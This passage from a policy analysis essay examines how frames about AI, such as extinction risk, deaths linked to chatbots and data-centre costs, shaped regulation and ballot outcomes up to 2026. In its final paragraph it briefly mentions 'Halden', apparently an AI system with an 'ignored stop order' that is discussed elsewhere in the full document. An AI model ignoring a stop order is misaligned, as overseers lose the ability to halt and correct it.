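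Between the surveys, support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. News coverage may have contributed, but OpenAI had also released ChatGPT in the meantime, and many officials could have tried it themselves. A before-and-after comparison can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of the coverage. Most officials (57%) thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years. That now seems less realistic because of data centres.

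### From the pause letter to the slowdown dispute

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. That May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Unlike the letter, the statement proposed no specific remedy and asked only that governments make the risk a priority.

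No government imposed the pause, but Britain responded. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. His government also created an institute to test advanced models. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025), a policy analysis, concludes that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells likewise thought that claims about existential risk seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action.

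The main changes were in the government's attention and its institutions. Kuszynski (2023) pointed out in *The AI Safety Summit was undermined by sci-fi catastrophism* that Britain was still leaving regulation to the existing bodies in each sector. The declaration was not binding, and the institute had no power to block a model. City AM's *Obsessing about the existential risk of god-like AI misses the point* welcomed the institute but warned that it was no substitute for regulation.

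Sunak also had his own reasons to adopt the frame, since he wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation. According to EUI's *Frontier AI, power and the public interest*, the officials behind that autumn's international initiatives promoted the idea that "frontier AI" had brought humanity to a turning point. Newspapers that covered Bletchley in those terms were therefore partly repeating the government's description.

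The frame returned with much more support in 2026. In July, politicians in London formally recognised AI as a national and global security threat, as Fortune (2026) reported. The same month, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories asked the US government to build the means to control the pace of AI development. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning of the danger to humanity. Days later, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that the leading laboratories must slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed.

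ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei's essay called for employee-like access for independent evaluators, common safety standards, and limits on how fast AI could progress unchecked. He also ranked possible agreements with rival governments by difficulty. A ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

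President Trump rejected the idea within days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that "negative forces" were raising things that won't happen, though he said guardrails were possible. Trump had already dismissed fears of extinction before Amodei's essay appeared, and his objection matched the race framing in his AI Action Plan from the year before.

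This frame had prominent sources, heavy coverage and a sympathetic public, so by the usual account of media influence it should have done well. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a late September survey in which 58% of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. In an AP-NORC poll the same month, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI (Ortutay and Sanders, Associated Press). Trump met AI leaders at the end of September, but no federal slowdown law had followed by the end of October.

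Several things besides the race frame stood in the way:

- Congress was divided. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought major safety legislation unlikely before a serious incident.
- Industry was divided too. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.
- A treaty would need China. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, found both leaders uninterested, and Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), from Chinese state media, presented the proposal as a way for American companies to protect their dominance.

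The remedy that moved fastest was access for outside evaluators, which companies could grant without anyone's permission. Anthropic committed to providing it, and OpenAI said it would do the same. OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety requirements, but only Congress could make those binding on companies that disagreed.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

Stories about children harmed by chatbots have an identifiable victim and company. They suggest that the company should pay or make its product safer, or that children should not have access to it.

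In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the companion service Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI. New York and California passed two of the first state laws on companion chatbots. New York's law, which the governor signed in May 2025, requires the chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they aren't talking to a human.

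California's law, SB 243, followed in October 2025. It requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, remind children at least every three hours to take a break, and take measures against showing minors sexually explicit content. People harmed by a violation can sue. The day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have prohibited offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage certain harms. He said the bill might amount to a ban on minors using such products.

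The August 2025 lawsuit came after Senator Steve Padilla had introduced California's SB 243 in January and after New York had enacted its law. The news from August may have helped SB 243 through its final votes. The Florida case is a more plausible cause of both laws, and the mother who brought it campaigned for SB 243. But in that case the death, the lawsuit and the coverage arrived together, so nobody can say what the legislature would have done if newspapers had framed the death as a failure of parenting or mental health care.

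Lawmakers adopted the milder remedies. SB 243 creates a duty of care for one kind of product and does not require independent audits or safety tests for dangerous capabilities. The law gives little support to the Centre for Future Generations' hope that anger about such deaths would lead to rules against catastrophic risk. States also had clear authority to act, since they already regulate consumer products and their courts hear injury claims.

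### Data centres on the ballot

In November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026).

The frame that won votes against data centers had little to do with the long-term future of AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control among voters' concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting over such problems for years. Voters could act on these concerns directly by voting to stop or restrict construction.

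Coverage probably helped these campaigns, but residents can notice a higher electricity bill or a building site without reading the news. The organising also came before much of the national attention. Measures tend to reach the ballot in places where opponents are already organised, so the 40 out of 41 result makes opinion look more uniform than it is. It is better evidence of what local opposition can do than of what the average town would choose.

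Data centres also featured in state and federal races. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes how Democrats in Texas campaigned on them. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, wanted to end a sales tax exemption for data centres that was projected to cost $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, the new governor-elect, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Their victories give people with these views more power over policy, but don't show that the issue won them votes, since Democrats did well in Texas generally.

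### Do concrete frames become law sooner?

The three cases seem to support the simple rule that concrete, local frames produce binding laws and frames about the distant future produce summits. Some research supports this. Schiff cites a study by Gilardi and colleagues which found that moral frames were less likely to predict a policy's adoption, and that more concrete frames increasingly replaced them. Early state AI laws also dealt mostly with particular uses. According to Hatz and colleagues, states enacted 14 of the 191 AI bills introduced in 2023, on subjects such as political deepfakes, privacy and police use of AI.

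The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Mousicos overlooks this law when writing that no federal AI laws had passed by late October 2026. Teenage victims had campaigned for the act, so it is still consistent with the general pattern.

But the rule has counterexamples. The table shows the time from a prominent event to a binding measure on a related subject, though the event did not necessarily cause the measure.

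| Starting event | Binding measure | Months | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | President Biden's executive order, October 2023 | 5 | The president alone |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | California's SB 53, September 2025 | 28 | State legislature and governor |
| Florida chatbot lawsuit, October 2024 | New York's chatbot law, May 2025 | 7 | State legislature and governor |
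| Florida chatbot lawsuit, October 2024 | California's SB 243, October 2025 | 12 | State legislature and governor |

Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. It was a binding response to a frame about the future, and it came within five months of the extinction statement. The statement wasn't the only reason for the order, which also dealt with many immediate harms. Trump later revoked the order, which showed how easily it could be undone.

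SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Newsom signed it two weeks before the law on companion chatbots. Legislators had introduced both bills in January 2025, so SB 53 was slightly faster measured from introduction, but the chatbot law took less than half as long measured from the news event.

The race frame, which presents AI as a contest for world leadership, is another exception. It is not local, yet in October 2022 it helped justify binding controls on chip exports. The administration already had the power to restrict exports and did not need a new law.

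Concrete frames can also fail. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres. The issue soon won dozens of local votes, but Congress had not passed the moratorium by the end of October. Job loss is also concrete and tops many surveys of what people fear from AI, but parliaments rarely propose compensating people for it.

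These results depend more on who has the authority to act than on how distant the danger is. A town can refuse a building permit, a state can regulate a product and a president can sign an order. Concrete frames often succeed because their remedies are small enough for a single authority to adopt. Limiting the most capable AI systems worldwide would require action by Congress and probably China, however vividly a journalist described the danger.

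Frames can influence who has that authority. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied early state AI laws through a survey of 129 legislators and case studies in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found that campaigners attached AI to whichever policy area offered the best chance of success, a tactic called "subsystem shopping". Halden's refused claims could go to legislators who handle insurance, its lost jobs to those who handle labour, and its ignored stop order to a technology committee or to none. The researchers also found that cooperation between the parties became harder once AI was tied to issues they already fought over, lobbying was better coordinated, and bills proposed stronger rules.
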